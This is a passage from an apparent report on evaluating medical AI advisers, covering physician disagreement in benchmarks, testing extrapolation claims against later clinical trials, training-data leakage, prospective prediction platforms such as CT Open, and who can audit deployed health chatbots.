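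The odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when information about the patient was missing or the question was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty didn't increase disagreement. This suggests that physicians can agree on what a good answer looks like even when the medicine is unsettled, which is encouraging for testing how advisers handle weak evidence. Testers should give the patient's age, illnesses and medicines in the question, unless they want to see whether the adviser asks for them. Missing information and ambiguity explain only a small part of the disagreement, though, so better questions won't remove most of it.

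Physicians can agree and still be wrong. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for not formally linking its criteria to the strength of medical evidence, so guidelines may not support an answer it counts as "correct". GAPS generates its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, using GRADE. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue that guidelines are also human summaries, which often hide uncertainty and differences between patients. They argue that developers should train and test medical AI on what happened to real patients after treatment.

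OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians rated answers by GPT-5.5 Instant above answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. The ratings are good evidence of what physicians think of the answers, but they can't show whether patients who followed them did better. An answer that claims more than the study behind it supports could also impress a physician who hasn't read that study.

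### Testing claims against later trials

The most direct test of an extrapolation is a later trial in the group to which the finding was extended. Testers could give an adviser the early studies, ask whether the finding will hold in that group, and compare the answer with the trial's results. For example, an adviser that had read only the adult trials of dulaglutide might have predicted weight loss in teenagers, which investigators did not find in the trial in young people.

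This example no longer works as a test, because current models have probably read about the youth trial. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, measured how serious this problem is. Four models predicted whether 675 late-stage cancer trials had run to completion, not whether the treatments worked. Given only a trial's design, without its title or registry number, the models supplied the exact registry number for 43 to 69 per cent of the trials.

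GPT-5.5's predictions were much less accurate for trials whose status became final after its training data ended. Its AUROC, where guessing gives 50, was 84.4 on the older trials and 64.7 on 136 later ones. Some of that drop may reflect differences between the two sets of trials. Memory can't explain all of the results, however, because Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-5.5 was largest on trials that could not have been in either model's training data.

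The test materials can also leak the answer. When a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the actual number, which is low if the trial stopped early. Fezzi found that the ratio of actual to planned patients scored 75.5 without any model, while the planned number alone did no better than guessing. A test of reach would have to use papers and drug labels as they stood before the later trial, since a revised label may already include that trial's result.

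A trial's outcome may appear in a press release or conference talk before its official results are posted, so choosing trials by the date of their official results doesn't ensure that a model hasn't seen the outcome. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) used a stricter rule for the older model Llama 3.1 70B. It counted a trial as unseen only if the trial finished and first posted results on or after 1 January 2024, with no linked publication of results before then. Of 7,207 trials, 152 qualified. The rule left almost no trials for testing two newer Claude models, which have later training data.

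The same researchers also replaced each drug with an unrelated one, such as the allergy medicine loratadine in trials on heart disease and metabolism. The predicted effects shrank, as they should if a model is using information about the drug. Testers could similarly change the target's age or illness and see whether an adviser's claim changes.

Collecting predictions before the results exist avoids most of these problems. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform designed to do this four times a year. Anyone can predict, for example, whether a drug will beat its comparison on a particular outcome. After three months, the platform scores only predictions about trials that reported in that period and had no public results before it. It searches for earlier results using two models with web search, a separate search engine and databases of papers. People who spent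 hours looking for earlier results from 50 of the selected trials found one doubtful case, a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

In the platform's initial tests on trials from 2025, simple statistical methods often matched and sometimes beat language models. Testers should therefore compare an adviser with a simple baseline, such as how often findings of that kind have carried over before.

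Testers could adapt CT Open to test reach, which it doesn't do now. Investigators register a trial's patients, treatment, comparison and outcome before it starts, which fixes the claim in advance. The adviser would read the earlier studies and state the probability that their finding will hold in the registered trial. Because CT Open chooses trials that are likely to report soon, testers would wait months for the results instead of years.

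One trial can't settle whether a claim was justified, because a small trial may miss a real effect and even a well-judged claim will sometimes fail. Over many trials, testers can check the adviser's calibration. Its claims are too broad if they come true much less often than it predicted, and too cautious if they come true much more often. People would still have to check the adviser's reasons for thinking a finding carries over, since it can carry over for a different reason.

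Testers should also check whether an adviser changes its claims when the evidence changes. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) uses Cochrane reviews (systematic summaries of medical research) to test models for outdated knowledge. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tests models on revised clinical guidelines, and separately counts answers that keep outdated content and answers that mix old and new recommendations. The outdated part of a mixed answer can be especially hard for a patient to spot because the rest is up to date.

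### Who can check a deployed adviser

Developers are in the best position to run these checks because they have the real conversations. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. It checks these conversations for possible factual errors using automated monitors designed to protect privacy. It reported in June 2026 that the share of health responses with at least one flagged issue had fallen by 71 per cent in two months. But it gave neither the share nor the monitors' false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't calculate how many errors remain. A monitor for factual errors may also miss a sentence that is accurate but omits a limit the patient needs to know.

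Companies that build an adviser on another developer's model can run many of the same checks. They write the adviser's instructions and often choose the documents it searches, so they can record both with each answer. A hospital that buys such a system could require those records in the contract.

Independent researchers with ordinary access can ask the same question about a fifteen-year-old and an eight-year-old, repeat it many times, and compare the answers with the published trial. But they need to know which model replied. When Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google supplied Gemini 3.6 Flash under the old name. Researchers also need the adviser's hidden instructions and the text it retrieved. Without the retrieved text, they can't tell whether an age limit is missing from an answer because the search results lacked it or because the model left it out.

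A fair sample of real questions is the hardest thing for outsiders to get, because health conversations are private. Invented questions tend to be clearer and more complete than the ones worried parents type. A developer could remove names and other identifying details and let approved reviewers read a random sample on the developer's computers. Reviewers would need to see answers that the automated check didn't flag as well as those it did, because they can't tell from flagged answers alone how much the check has missed.
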